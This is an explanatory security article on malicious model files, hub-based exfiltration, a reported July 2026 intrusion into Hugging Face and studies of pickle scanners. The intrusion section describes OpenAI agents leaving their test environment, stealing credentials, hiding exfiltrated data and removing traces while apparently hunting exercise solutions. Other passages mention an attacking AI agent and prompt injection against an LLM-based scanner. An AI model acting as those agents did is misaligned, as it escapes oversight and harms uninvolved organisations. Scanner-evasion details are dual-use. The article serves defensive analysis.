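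| Final program uploads stolen data | Another domain | Never starts |

The final program collected browser passwords and cookies, Discord data, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. The attacker kept the program entirely outside the repository, which made it easy to replace but also meant that one refused connection was enough to stop the attack.

A denylist would have done much worse. Defenders had no obvious reason to block the text-sharing service, an ordinary public website, and most learned of the attacker's domains only from HiddenLayer's report. After the report, a denylist was useful. The scripts in the six related repositories had a different hash from the one in the fake Privacy Filter, so a rule based on the first script's hash would have missed them. But all seven repositories' scripts fetched their command from the same document, so a proxy rule blocking that document's address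 would have stopped them all. HiddenLayer also recommends searching old connection records for these destinations, which can reveal machines the attack reached before the destinations were blocked.

It is unclear how many people the attack harmed. The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and topped the hub's list of trending repositories. HiddenLayer considers these figures almost certainly inflated to make the repository look legitimate. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two seemingly automatic patterns. The attack failed on Linux and macOS when it tried to run the fetched command.

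Many of the victims were probably on personal computers, where strict egress control is hardest to apply. An administrator can list a training server's few legitimate destinations in an afternoon, but someone browsing the web on a laptop may visit hundreds of new sites in a month.

### When stolen data leaves through the hub

The strict list that defeats the fake Privacy Filter does not stop the campaign JFrog reported in November 2026, in which a new account published a supposed version of the language model Llama. Its code read the program's environment settings, where servers often keep passwords and access keys, and looked for the access token that Kubernetes, a container-management system, gives to the programs it runs. It then saved the results as a new file in the attacker's Hugging Face repository, using an access token that the attacker had included in the code.

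According to ThreatRoundup, the attacker had no separate control server. The model came from Hugging Face and the stolen data went back there, so a firewall, DNS filter or address allowlist would have permitted both connections. Limiting the victim's own Hugging Face account to downloads would not have stopped the upload, because the code used the attacker's account.

The campaign failed for other reasons. JFrog concluded that an AI agent called ARTEX, built to attack computer systems, had written, uploaded and tested the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later, the same account released a second model, which had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. JFrog found no sign of a real victim, and Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day.

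An inspecting proxy could have distinguished downloading a model from committing a file to a repository, because the two use different kinds of web request and different paths on the site. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers that load models download from Hugging Face but not commit to it, and gives a proxy rule for this. The rule suits a server that only runs models. A researcher who publishes from a machine that also loads models needs an exception, which should cover only the organisation's own repositories.

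The rule also has to cover datasets, not just models. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026), written for JFrog, describes an April 2026 case in which the stolen files went into private datasets. ThreatRoundup's rule covers only the path for model repositories, so an administrator who copied it unchanged would leave datasets open.

That earlier attack began with a JavaScript package whose installation script downloaded the malware from a Hugging Face repository. A server that could contact only the hub would still have downloaded the malware and its later updates. The uploads, however, depended on an order from a control server at a fixed IP address, which supplied the access token for the private datasets and the name of the folder to steal. Blocking that address, or permitting only the hub, would have stopped the order and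 prevented the upload. The attackers in the November campaign removed this weakness by putting the token in the file itself.

Like Hugging Face, other popular services carry stolen data for people they have never approved. In October 2026, the company Aikido Security found 42 phishing pages, which imitate real login pages to collect passwords, among user-hosted applications on Hugging Face. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands* reports that 25 of them sent the data to Telegram, 11 to Discord and six to online form services. Each popular service that an organisation permits for ordinary work gives an attacker another possible way to send stolen data out.

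A private mirror is more useful here than at the download stage. If a server can contact only the mirror, and the mirror accepts no uploads for the hub, the code from the November campaign can't send out the data it has collected. The administrator doesn't need to decrypt traffic or tell one kind of web request from another.

Even then, the code keeps whatever access it has inside the organisation. A stolen Kubernetes token may let it start programs on other machines in the same cluster or read secrets stored there, and those connections never reach the firewall at the edge of the network. Stopping them takes a token with very few permissions and separate rules for traffic between internal machines.

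## How did a dataset open the way into Hugging Face in July 2026?

In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face through its dataset-processing software, which already had an allowlist of addresses. The list blocked the first attempt but did not apply to the next two, which succeeded. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, while it was still working out whether any customer data was involved, and published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The intruder was a group of about 700 OpenAI agents that had left their test environment, according to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a later study of the public evidence.

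### Two descriptions of the first route

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said that a malicious dataset had run code on a worker in two ways, through a "remote-code dataset loader" and through a template in the dataset's configuration. The first description suggested that the worker had run a Python script that came with the dataset. This puzzled the programmer Simon Willison, because Hugging Face's datasets library had removed its trust_remote_code setting in July 2025. His best guess was that an older version of the library was involved.

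The timeline describes the first route differently from the July 16 description. According to the summary that Schneier on Security quotes, the worker read local files and returned their contents, and only the second route ran code. Elastic says that the timeline "clarifies" the two routes, but for the first route it amounts to a correction. The difference affects the remedy, because removing support for dataset scripts would have closed the route in the July 16 description but not the one in the timeline.

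### The worker's own files

Both routes went through the same loader, which reads its instructions from a dataset's configuration. *The Hugging Face Breach Was Not a Prompt Injection Problem* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the first route used HDF5's external raw storage. The intruder's configuration listed HDF5 files that pointed to the worker's own disk. When the worker built the splits, it returned its source code and environment settings as rows of the dataset.

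The files were valid HDF5 and contained no malicious program for an antivirus scanner to find. The HDF Group, which maintains the format, says in *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* that the incident did not involve a vulnerability in HDF5. External raw storage is a documented feature, present since version 1.0.0. The HDF Group calls the attack a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone who lacks permission to do something gets a program that has permission to do it for them. In this case, the worker was allowed to read its own settings, and it read them on the instructions of an uploader who was not.

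The HDF Group has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its reasoning is sound. The library cannot determine whether the person who wrote a file is entitled to see what the file refers to, but people who run a service that accepts files from strangers know that those strangers are not. Even so, the maintainers are now discussing whether HDF5 should offer a restricted mode for untrusted files.

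noze says that the intruder used the second route later. This time the configuration contained a template in a field meant for a number. The loader evaluated the template instead of rejecting it, and the intruder's code ran inside a production worker. A check that the field contained a number would have stopped this particular template. The source code from the first route may have helped the intruder find the flaw, since it showed how the worker handled configurations.

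### Why the allowlist did not apply

According to a secondary account of the timeline by the security vendor Anzenna, the intruder first gave the worker a remote address to fetch. The address belonged to the metadata service, an internal service that gives machines in a cloud provider's data centre information about themselves, including temporary credentials. Outsiders can't reach this service, so the intruder needed the worker to make the request. The datasets library's allowlist permitted only addresses on Hugging Face's own platform, so the library rejected this one before fetching anything.

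The intruder then stopped requesting remote addresses. As Callahan points out, the two successful routes were a local file read and local code execution, so the library had no address to check against its list. The HDF5 files and the configuration reached the worker from the hub, which the list permitted.

Anzenna counts the allowlist among the controls that held. That is fair, because it blocked every request it was designed to block, including the initial one to the metadata service. But it covered only requests made through the datasets library. Once the second route succeeded and the intruder's own code was running in the worker, that code could contact the metadata service directly, because no network rule blocked it. According to noze, the intruder collected the machine's credentials there.

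Callahan's conclusion that network defence was "irrelevant to this attack" is right about the entry but too strong for what followed. Blocking workers from contacting the metadata service, as Hugging Face has since done, would have cut off one of the intruder's main sources of credentials. Another network control, which let only approved machines connect to the hub's main database, did work. Anzenna reports that two attempts to connect timed out.

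### From one worker to several clusters

The intruder then relied mostly on credentials. It used a fixed password in the worker's environment to read an internal database belonging to the dataset service. The credentials from the metadata service gave it the identity of the machine running the worker. Anzenna says two of Hugging Face's own settings then helped it take full control of that machine: a storage program had permission to start other programs anywhere in the cluster, and no rule stopped programs from starting with full access to their host. The intruder soon had programs running on eleven machines.

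The intruder also read a stored secret that held 136 keys. One gave access to the company's private network. Another belonged to an internal service that connected the clusters. Hugging Face had used this credential for all the clusters and given it administrator rights, which let the intruder become administrator of two of them within one second.

The intruder also obtained permission to change some of Hugging Face's source code. According to noze, it opened a pull request (a proposal to change code) to test the system that automatically builds the company's software. Anzenna says that a policy on what the build system may run blocked the intruder's malicious build script. Every attempt to change anything in the cloud account also failed because the intruder lacked permission.

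noze gives the number of recovered actions for each day:

| Day in July | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment, setting up a command channel |
| 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 | 7,677 | Entering and spreading through Hugging Face's clusters |
| 12 | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 | 1,130 | Sending data out, trying to keep access, removing traces |

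The total of about 17,600 actions overstates how many chances Hugging Face's defences had to respond. Anzenna points out that the 4,914 actions of the first two days took place on other organisations' systems, so at most about 12,700 could have involved Hugging Face, and many of those failed. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face later corrected its wording to say that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the activity inside its systems lasted only about two and a half.

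Several of Hugging Face's monitoring systems raised weak signals of the intrusion, and an AI-based tool combined them into a clear sign of an attack, but it rated the alert too low to page anyone. noze says that nothing combined the signals at the time. Hugging Face credited the discovery to this kind of correlation in its first disclosure, which supports the first account. It is not clear how much the missed page delayed the response.

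### Stolen data in public datasets

The intruder used Hugging Face's own hub to get results back from the company's internal machines. Part of the output came back through the hub's public interface, and part through datasets that the intruder controlled and read from outside. According to noze, when direct outbound traffic was blocked, the intruder relayed its connections through a public application hosted on the hub. Swarm traces also lists DNS requests among the ways data left.

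A company that uses the hub can block its servers from uploading to it. Hugging Face can't apply that rule as easily to its own workers, because they publish converted datasets. It could still limit which repositories the workers can write to, but the intruder also had stolen tokens and accounts of its own.

HiddenLayer found two of the intruder's dataset repositories open to anonymous visitors. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, which carries HiddenLayer's report, they held 544 objects, and HiddenLayer retrieved 510 of them. These included the intruder's tools, the output of its commands and stolen files with most of their contents intact. Other visitors could have downloaded the same files while the repositories were open. Hugging Face's malware checks had also sent copies to VirusTotal, where paying researchers can still get them. Because other people could obtain the stolen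 credentials, replacing them was essential even if the intruder never used them again.

Searching the traffic for secrets would have caught only part of the theft, because the intruder had compressed and disguised much of what it sent. Hugging Face's first automated search of the captured data found about a quarter of the secrets that turned up after its analysts worked out the encoding.

### What the intruder accessed, and what it left alone

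Hugging Face says the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets. Their names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym and CyberGym, collections of security exercises of the kind OpenAI was using in its test. Both companies believe the agent was looking for solutions to the exercises. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the timeline originally said the five datasets contained solutions, as several accounts still do, but that Hugging Face changed this on 30 July to say they appeared to be connected to the two collections. The intruder also read records of people's searches through the dataset service.

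That list covers customers' material only. The intruder reached far more of Hugging Face's own, including service credentials, source code and the internal database.

Hugging Face reports several checks on whether the intruder had changed anything:

- It found no sign of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces.
- Its published packages and container images (ready-made bundles of software for servers) match the hashes it expected.
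- Its source code contains no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to automated jobs.
- The intruder read the internal database but did not write to it, and network records show no bulk copying.

The hash comparison matters most to people outside the company, because a changed package could have spread the attack to everyone who installed it. If the intruder could not alter the recorded hashes, the match is strong evidence that nobody replaced a finished package, but only the review of commits could rule out malicious code added to the source before the package was built.

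The finding about bulk copying is weaker. Network traffic records show how much data moved and where it went, so they can rule out the copying of a large database. They are little help in detecting small thefts, such as a password of only a few bytes. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns that finding no bulk extraction in the records Hugging Face reviewed does not mean that no material left. The files HiddenLayer retrieved show that some did.

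### The repairs

Hugging Face closed both routes in the loader, removed the intruder from its clusters, and revoked and replaced the credentials the intruder had touched. As a precaution, it also began replacing other credentials and advised users to replace their own access tokens. According to the first disclosure, the company rebuilt the compromised machines. Callahan says it later rebuilt the affected cluster from scratch, blocked workers from the metadata service, and gave the connecting service a separate credential for each cluster.

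Closing the two routes fixes the faults this intruder used, while the other repairs limit what a future intruder can do after finding a new fault. For example, with separate credentials, someone who breaks into one cluster no longer becomes administrator of the others. Hugging Face also introduced stricter rules on what its clusters may start and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

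### How much one case can show

Much of this account comes from Hugging Face, which had reason to present the damage as limited, but other evidence supports parts of it. The company recovered some of the agent's logs from an outside machine that the agent had used as a base, so its reconstruction does not depend only on its own records. Hacktron's *How an OpenAI Model Hacked Hugging Face* notes that the fixes to the loader are public, so outsiders can examine the faults themselves.

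OpenAI's investigation confirmed the theft of credentials. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials while investigating its agents' actions, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so, and OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

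breached.company, a small security news site, counts four independent accounts, from OpenAI, Hugging Face, JFrog, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, and says that they agree on the forensic findings. "Independent" is generous for OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, and for JFrog, whose product the agents had exploited on the way. It fits METR and Redwood better, as they took no payment for their work. The entry routes and the theft of credentials are therefore well supported, while the claim that the intruder changed nothing rests mainly on Hugging Face's own checks. The list of what the intruder accessed may also be incomplete. Swarm traces, published two months after the timeline, reports many previously unknown behaviours, and its findings include searches of the company's internal Slack messages.

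One well-documented case shows that a malicious dataset can get past a working address allowlist, but not how often this happens. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* also stresses how unusual the attacker was, a highly capable system whose safeguards OpenAI had reduced for the test. Many attackers would have given up sooner. But Anzenna argues that a competent human tester would have recognised every weakness involved, so other attackers could use the same ones.

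Nobody knows how many other services would return their own files to an uploader in the same way. The HDF Group has asked the people who run converters, viewers and data repositories whether their software opens HDF5 files from strangers, and whether any of their users need external storage.

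## How well do scanners detect malicious model files?

The hub, scanning proxies and private mirrors usually rely on a model scanner, which examines a model file for signs of malicious code before anyone loads it. Four research teams have published tests of these scanners since August 2025. The best-known scanners detected nearly every malicious file in some tests and none in others.

### How a scanner reaches a verdict

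Most model scanners are static, meaning they read a file without running it. To check a pickle file, a static scanner collects the names of the functions and classes that the file's instructions would import and looks them up in a list. ModelScan, an open-source scanner from the company Protect AI, mainly uses a denylist of dangerous functions. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist that contains only a few of Python's built-in names. PickleScan, also open source, uses both kinds of list, and some functions are on neither.

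Hugging Face's version of PickleScan leaves users to judge those unlisted functions. Of the 8,859 popular files with a valid scan result that Qin and colleagues examined, Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, doubt that users can make this judgement. Users may stop reading warnings if they keep seeing them on harmless files, and many dangerous functions have names that look harmless.

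A dynamic scanner loads the model and records the resulting requests to the operating system. ModelTracer, which Casey and colleagues built, looks for requests that suggest an attack, such as starting another program. This can reveal harmful behaviour even if the file's instructions look ordinary, but only if the behaviour occurs during the test. Dynamic scanning also takes more computing power than reading the file, and it is dangerous outside an isolated machine because the scanner has to open the malicious file. Qin and colleagues left ModelTracer out of their comparison for that reason.

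SafePickle, from Ohayon and colleagues, scans files without a list of functions. It calculates what share of a file's instructions belongs to each type, such as GLOBAL or REDUCE. A machine-learning model trained on labeled files then uses these shares to classify the file as malicious or harmless.

Pradhan and colleagues list five scanners for Hugging Face. Three of them, PickleScan and the products from JFrog and Protect AI, specialise in models. ClamAV only compares files with signatures of known malware, and VirusTotal combines the results of dozens of antivirus engines. Outside researchers can't run Hugging Face's closed-source scanners on their own machines, so they test them by uploading sample files.

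### Three scanners on the same files

Four figures describe a scanner's performance. Coverage is the share of files it can scan at all. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless files that it wrongly flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of malicious files that it misses. The F1 score combines both kinds of error into a number between 0 and 1:

F1 = (2 × malicious files caught) ÷ (2 × malicious files caught + false alarms + malicious files missed)

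Qin and colleagues first tested ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling on 706 harmless files and nine malicious ones. PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of the 706 (25.1%). Fickling flagged 99.6% of the harmless files it could scan. ModelScan flagged only 4.2%, but it could scan 69.8% of the whole set.

These harmless files were not typical of uploads to Hugging Face, which had no valid scan result for 685 of them and had labelled the other 21 "unsafe". PickleScan's false-positive rate on ordinary uploads may therefore be quite different.

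All three scanners flagged each of the 21 "unsafe" files. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of models that find objects in images. These files use Python's getattr function, which fetches a named part of an object, to get a method of the model's detection module. An attacker can use getattr to reach a function that runs commands. A scanner that only checks names against a list has to treat both uses alike.

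Qin and colleagues then built a larger benchmark, PickleBench, by adding 336 files from Kellas and colleagues' collection. It has 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones. They also tested their own scanner, DITTO, on it.

| Scanner | Files scanned | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 (79.3%) | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 (98.3%) | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 |
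| Fickling | 1,039 (98.9%) | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 |
| DITTO | 1,051 (100%) | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 |

The error rates and F1 scores cover only the files that each scanner could scan. PickleScan's 0% miss rate therefore excludes seven malicious files packaged in ways that none of the three existing scanners could handle. ModelScan missed seven of the malicious files it scanned, and its 8.4% miss rate implies that it scanned 83 of the 92 malicious files. Counting the nine it could not scan, it failed to catch 16 of the 92, or about 17%.

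An organisation can close this gap by refusing every file its scanner can't read. In the benchmark, doing this with ModelScan would have blocked about 200 harmless files along with the nine malicious ones.

### Incomplete lists

A denylist has few obvious entries, such as exec, but many ordinary library functions call them internally. Liu and colleagues searched Python's standard library and three popular packages for such functions and found 133 that an attacker could exploit. About half of these run code, and most of the others read or write files.

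Of the four scanners tested on these functions, Protect AI's service on Hugging Face did best, but it still missed 89% of them. The other three, open-source PickleScan, open-source ModelScan and the PickleScan service on Hugging Face, missed nearly all.

Much of the search was automated. A program narrowed down the candidates, and a language model wrote 104 working examples, which the team checked by hand. An attacker could use similar methods, so people who maintain a denylist by hand will probably struggle to keep up.

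Pradhan and colleagues went beyond the usual libraries. In one of their three attacks, the model file calls a function from a PyPI package designed to run commands, and in another, it calls a function in a Python file that comes with the model. Both require the victim to obtain the extra code and turn off PyTorch's restricted loading. The third attack depends on an altered package. The team inserted each attack into 1,000 popular text-generation models and tested 3,000 harmless models.

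| Tool | PyPI package (of 1,000) | Accompanying file (of 1,000) | Altered package (of 1,000) | Harmless models flagged (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 907 | 953 | 821 | 0 |

Fickling caught every attack because none of the functions they used was on its short allowlist, but it also flagged 94% of the harmless models. ModelTracer had the best balance, detecting 89% of the attacks with no false alarms. Pradhan and colleagues attribute its misses to an incomplete list of suspicious requests to the operating system, so even a dynamic scanner can miss attacks because its list is incomplete. In a smaller test, ModelTracer also missed some attacks that did nothing if they detected a virtual machine, which scanners often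 use as a sandbox.

Disguising the code made some attacks easier to catch because the disguised versions had to import an extra library. No allowlist included that library, and ClamAV also flagged it.

### Unread containers

Pickle data often comes inside an archive or a compressed file, and a scanner has to find it before checking it. A loading-path mismatch is a difference between how the scanner and the real loader read a file. If the loader can unpack a file that the scanner can't, the scanner misses the instructions that will run.

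Liu and colleagues found 22 ways in which five machine-learning libraries reach pickle data inside a file, and all four scanners missed 19 of them completely. They tested the scanners with an obvious attack, a direct call to the operating system, which every scanner caught in a plain pickle file. The scanners failed because they did not find the pickle data, so adding functions to a denylist would not have helped. Protect AI's service again did best, but it handled only three of the 22, some only in part.

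Libraries have many ways to load a model file because they support features that people use. Model files are large, so libraries support several kinds of compression. Libraries also bundle the weights with configuration files, sometimes with one archive inside another. A library may still open an old format years after it stopped saving files in it, and a scanner's developers may not know that the format still works.

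Qin and colleagues used seven of these packaged examples in their benchmark. These were the only malicious files that none of the three existing scanners could read.

### Broken files

Some malicious files contain an error that stops the scanner but not the attack. The loader may tolerate the error or run the harmful code before reaching it. Liu and colleagues found nine ways to make scanners fail like this, and seven of them got past all four scanners. Some of the failures arose in the scanners' own code and others in the standard Python library for reading ZIP archives.

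In February 2025, Karlo Zanki of the security company ReversingLabs reported malicious models in two Hugging Face repositories that used a technique the company named nullifAI. Ohayon and colleagues write that the files contained corrupt pickle data, with the harmful call near the start. A scanner that stops when it reaches the corrupt part can miss the call, even though the call isn't hidden.

Ohayon and colleagues later tested several scanners on four files from the nullifAI incident and on a malicious Joblib file that most of the hub's scanners had labelled safe. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught four of the five, Fickling caught one, and ClamAV and VirusTotal caught none. PickleScan probably missed the Joblib file, which would mean it can now detect the nullifAI files. But it also flagged every harmless file in the team's main collection, so its four detections are weak evidence that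 it can tell malicious files from harmless ones.

### Altered state

A scanner can read every instruction correctly and still be wrong about what the file will do, because an instruction's meaning can depend on something that has changed, as in the attack on Python's function registry described earlier. Qin and colleagues built two examples of this attack. ModelScan read both and reported nothing. PickleScan flagged both, but only because it did not recognise the module that manages the registry, and it did not identify the function each file would call. A bug in Fickling's parser stopped it from reading either file.

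The altered-package attack by Pradhan and colleagues changes the victim's Python installation instead. The attacker publishes a package that replaces a standard class with an altered version, and uses the model's instructions to ask the user to install it. The model file then imports that class, which is on most allowlists, including PyTorch's.

The 63% evasion rate that Pradhan and colleagues report is for this variant. It is the average miss rate over the five tools in the table above, one of which is a restricted loader and not a scanner. It is not the chance of getting past any particular scanner, since PickleScan and ModelScan missed every example and Fickling caught them all.

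The paper's claim that the attacks evade ten scanners and four model hubs also needs some qualification. The ten scanners are the five tools in the table and the five on Hugging Face, so PickleScan is counted twice. The team uploaded only a few sample files to the hubs, and only Hugging Face scanned them. OpenCSG's scanner did not examine the uploads, and ModelScope and GitHub have no scanner for models. On Hugging Face, the altered-package sample got past all five scanners, but PickleScan marked the samples of the other two attacks as suspicious.

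The attack is also less useful than its evasion rate suggests. Someone who can persuade a victim to install an altered package can usually put the harmful code in that package, without using a model file. The result still shows a weakness in allowlists, because a scanner that examines only the model can't verify that the installed packages are genuine.

### Tools that look beyond names

To handle unread containers, DITTO lets the real machine-learning library open the file. Just before the library starts the pickle machine, DITTO takes over and works through the instructions itself. It puts a placeholder wherever the file would import, call or change something sensitive, so the harmful code does not run. It then keeps only the steps connected to those placeholders. For one malicious model, this reduced 258 recorded steps to two, which showed that the file passed the attacker's text to a function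 that runs it as code.

A semantic analyser, which is a large language model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default), then checks whether the remaining steps look like normal rebuilding of a model or an attack. This lets DITTO accept a YOLO file that uses getattr to fetch part of a detection module. DITTO takes 4.2 seconds per file on average, compared with a quarter of a second or less for the three older scanners.

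DITTO's results depend heavily on which language model does the judging. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files and its F1 fell to 0.830. Most of those 24 were demonstrations that did no real damage, such as running a command to print a message. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no mistakes. With the default model, it produced 20 false alarms over three runs. In seven of them, the model found nothing malicious in its written reasoning but still gave the verdict "likely malicious".

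A language model also gives attackers a new target, because they can put instructions in the file for it to ignore the danger. DITTO detected one such attack in a preliminary test, but Qin and colleagues accept that a more sophisticated one might succeed. Users can check the verdict against the list of recorded steps, which does not depend on the language model.

SafePickle is much faster, taking under a millisecond per file by its authors' measurements. Its best classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. On their own collection of 648 harmless and 79 malicious files, Ohayon and colleagues report an F1 of 90.01%, against 62.75% for Fickling, the best of the existing scanners. This comparison overstates SafePickle's lead, because its score appears to average separate F1 scores for malicious and harmless files, whereas PickleScan's and ClamAV's scores count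 only the malicious ones. The reported percentages are consistent with the classifier catching 14 of 16 malicious test files and wrongly flagging four of 130 harmless ones. Calculated in the same way as the scanners' scores, this gives an F1 of about 82%, still well ahead of Fickling.

SafePickle did worse on files from another source. When Ohayon and colleagues trained it on their own collection and tested it on one from Kellas and colleagues, it caught 93% of the malicious files but also flagged 39% of the harmless ones. They report an F1 of 81.22%, below PickleScan's 86.79% in the same table. The 81.22% figure seems too high, because these rates on 82 malicious and 255 harmless files would give an F1 of about 59%.

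SafePickle also caught all nine evasive files that the team recreated from the study by Liu and colleagues. Ohayon and colleagues have not tested it against an attacker who knows how the classifier works, and leave that to future work. The classifier measures only the proportions of different instructions, so adding harmless instructions might make a malicious file look normal. The team has published its data but not its code, which is proprietary.

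### Why the studies disagree

Results for the same three scanners differ widely across three of the studies. Each cell below gives the share of harmless files flagged, followed by the share of malicious files missed.

| Test | ModelScan | PickleScan | Fickling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 4.9% / 8.4% | 28.7% / 0% | 99.5% / 1.2% |
| Pradhan and colleagues | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 94.5% / 0% |
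| Ohayon and colleagues, own files | 100% / 0% | 100% / 2.5% | 14.3% / 42.9% |
| Ohayon and colleagues, files from Kellas and colleagues | 100% / 0% | 7.5% / 2.8% | 42.9% / 11.8% |

Part of the difference comes from the choice of files. Pradhan and colleagues used popular models as harmless examples and checked that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged them. One of those scanners is a version of PickleScan, so PickleScan was unlikely to raise false alarms on these files, and it raised none.

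ModelScan's false alarm rate varied widely between studies. When Ohayon and colleagues ran it on the collection of Kellas and colleagues, it flagged every harmless file. Qin and colleagues' benchmark includes about 250 harmless files from the same collection, but ModelScan flagged fewer than 40 harmless files in the entire benchmark, so the choice of files can't explain the difference. Different versions of the tool may account for some of it, but Ohayon and colleagues used the same version as Pradhan and colleagues, who saw no false alarms. The most likely cause is that the teams counted warnings differently. Ohayon and colleagues treated a file as flagged if ModelScan's report listed any issue.

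Two different benchmarks are called PickleBench, and their scores can't be compared. The one by Qin and colleagues is a fixed set of 1,051 files, most of them from model hubs or earlier research, while the one by Pradhan and colleagues is a program that inserts new attacks into harmless models.

The teams also tested scanners on attacks of their own design. Liu and colleagues and Pradhan and colleagues both set out to find files that scanners would miss, so their evasion rates show what a skilled attacker could achieve, not what share of real attacks succeeds. Only two of Qin and colleagues' 92 malicious files were attacks they had invented.

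Scanners do far better on malicious files that others have already found on the hub. Pradhan and colleagues ran the five tools on 85 such files from MalHug, an earlier study that searched about 760,000 models. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84, Fickling and PyTorch's restricted loader caught all 85, and ModelTracer caught 63. Most of these attacks used Python's exec function, which is on nearly every denylist. The sample can't include attacks that nobody has detected, so it probably makes the scanners look better than they are. But the results show that scanners catch the simple attacks that make up much of what has been found so far.

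### What developers have fixed

Developers have fixed some of the scanners' flaws after researchers reported them. One older trick was to put a harmful pickle after a harmless one, because scanners stopped after the first. PickleScan's developers fixed this, and PickleScan caught all five examples that Pradhan and colleagues tried, while ModelScan caught none.

Protect AI accepted some of the reports from Liu and colleagues, including ones on nested archives and compressed files, and updated its online scanner. As of 2025, the team had received $6,000 in rewards and had more than 40 reports awaiting review. By August 2026, when the USENIX Security version of the study came out, its rewards had reached $12,000.

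The open-source scanners have improved less. Pradhan and colleagues tested newer versions of PickleScan and ModelScan on 57 of the function-based attacks by Liu and colleagues. PickleScan caught seven and ModelScan caught none. In their 2026 study, Qin and colleagues used the latest available versions, which still could not read any of the seven packaged examples.

Pradhan and colleagues said they would report their attacks to Hugging Face, PyTorch and Trail of Bits. They also wrote experimental patches that check whether someone has tampered with the Python installation. The patches raised the F1 score of PyTorch's restricted loader by 19% and Fickling's by 5%.

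Developers of machine-learning libraries can also remove a risky loading route, so scanners no longer have to handle it. Keras did this for one route in version 3.9.0. The developers of TorchServe, which runs PyTorch models on servers, told Liu and colleagues that the route they reported was an intentional feature. NVIDIA closed one of two routes in NeMo, its toolkit for building AI models, but postponed a decision on the other for a year because closing it would have made the software unusable.

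## Could a better scanner solve the problem?

Most of the misses in these tests had causes that developers can fix, such as a dangerous function missing from a list or a type of archive the scanner could not unpack. But there is also a mathematical limit on what any scanner can do.

### The limit in principle

*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) deals with the sets of numbers that programs can produce. Rice's theorem states that if some of these sets have a property and others lack it, such as containing the number 7, no method can correctly decide for every program whether its set has that property. Computer scientists now apply the theorem to program behaviour in general. That includes whether running a file would ever delete anything, but not whether the file's text contains the word "exec", which a scanner can always determine.

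Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, made a similar argument about security. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs, and supposed that somebody had written a perfect detector, D, which always reports correctly whether a program is a virus. Someone else could then write a program, CV, that runs D on CV itself and does the opposite of what D predicts:

- If D reports that CV is a virus, CV infects nothing, so D is wrong.
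- If D reports that CV is not a virus, CV infects other programs, so D is wrong again.

A perfect detector can't exist. Suppose a model file contains code that steals a password only if the detector has cleared the file. If the detector clears the file, it has missed an attack, and if it flags the file, it has flagged one that never steals the password.

CV contains the victim's scanner, which real malware usually doesn't. Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, gives a proof that doesn't need this feature. It relies on Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. Evans takes an arbitrary program, redirects any changes it makes to files into temporary copies, and adds an infection step at the end. The combined program infects something only if the original program finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore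 decide whether any program finishes, which Turing showed is impossible.

These results don't set a minimum error rate for detectors, so a scanner could still be right about nearly every file that anyone uploads. Rice noted that special methods would exist for particular functions. Scanners missed most of the dangerous functions that Liu and colleagues collected because those functions weren't on the scanners' lists, not because of the theorem.

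### Refusing what cannot be shown safe

As Evans points out, a scanner can avoid missing any virus by flagging every program, or avoid all false alarms by flagging none. Cohen also suggested accepting some errors of both kinds to catch many viruses. *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2004) replaces exact detection with an assessment of risk, which a program can carry out for a large class of behaviours. When files come from strangers, a defender can choose to refuse any that the scanner can't show to be safe.

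Pickle suits this approach better than most programming languages. Its own instructions contain no loops or conditions, so a scanner can read them once and record the imports and calls in order. Developers also add new instructions but never change what an existing one means, according to the comments in *"Executable documentation" for the pickle module*, Chromium's copy of a Python source file.

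A file can call exec, which can run any Python program, so predicting what the call will do is again the general problem of predicting what an arbitrary program will do. A scanner can avoid this problem by rejecting every file that calls exec.

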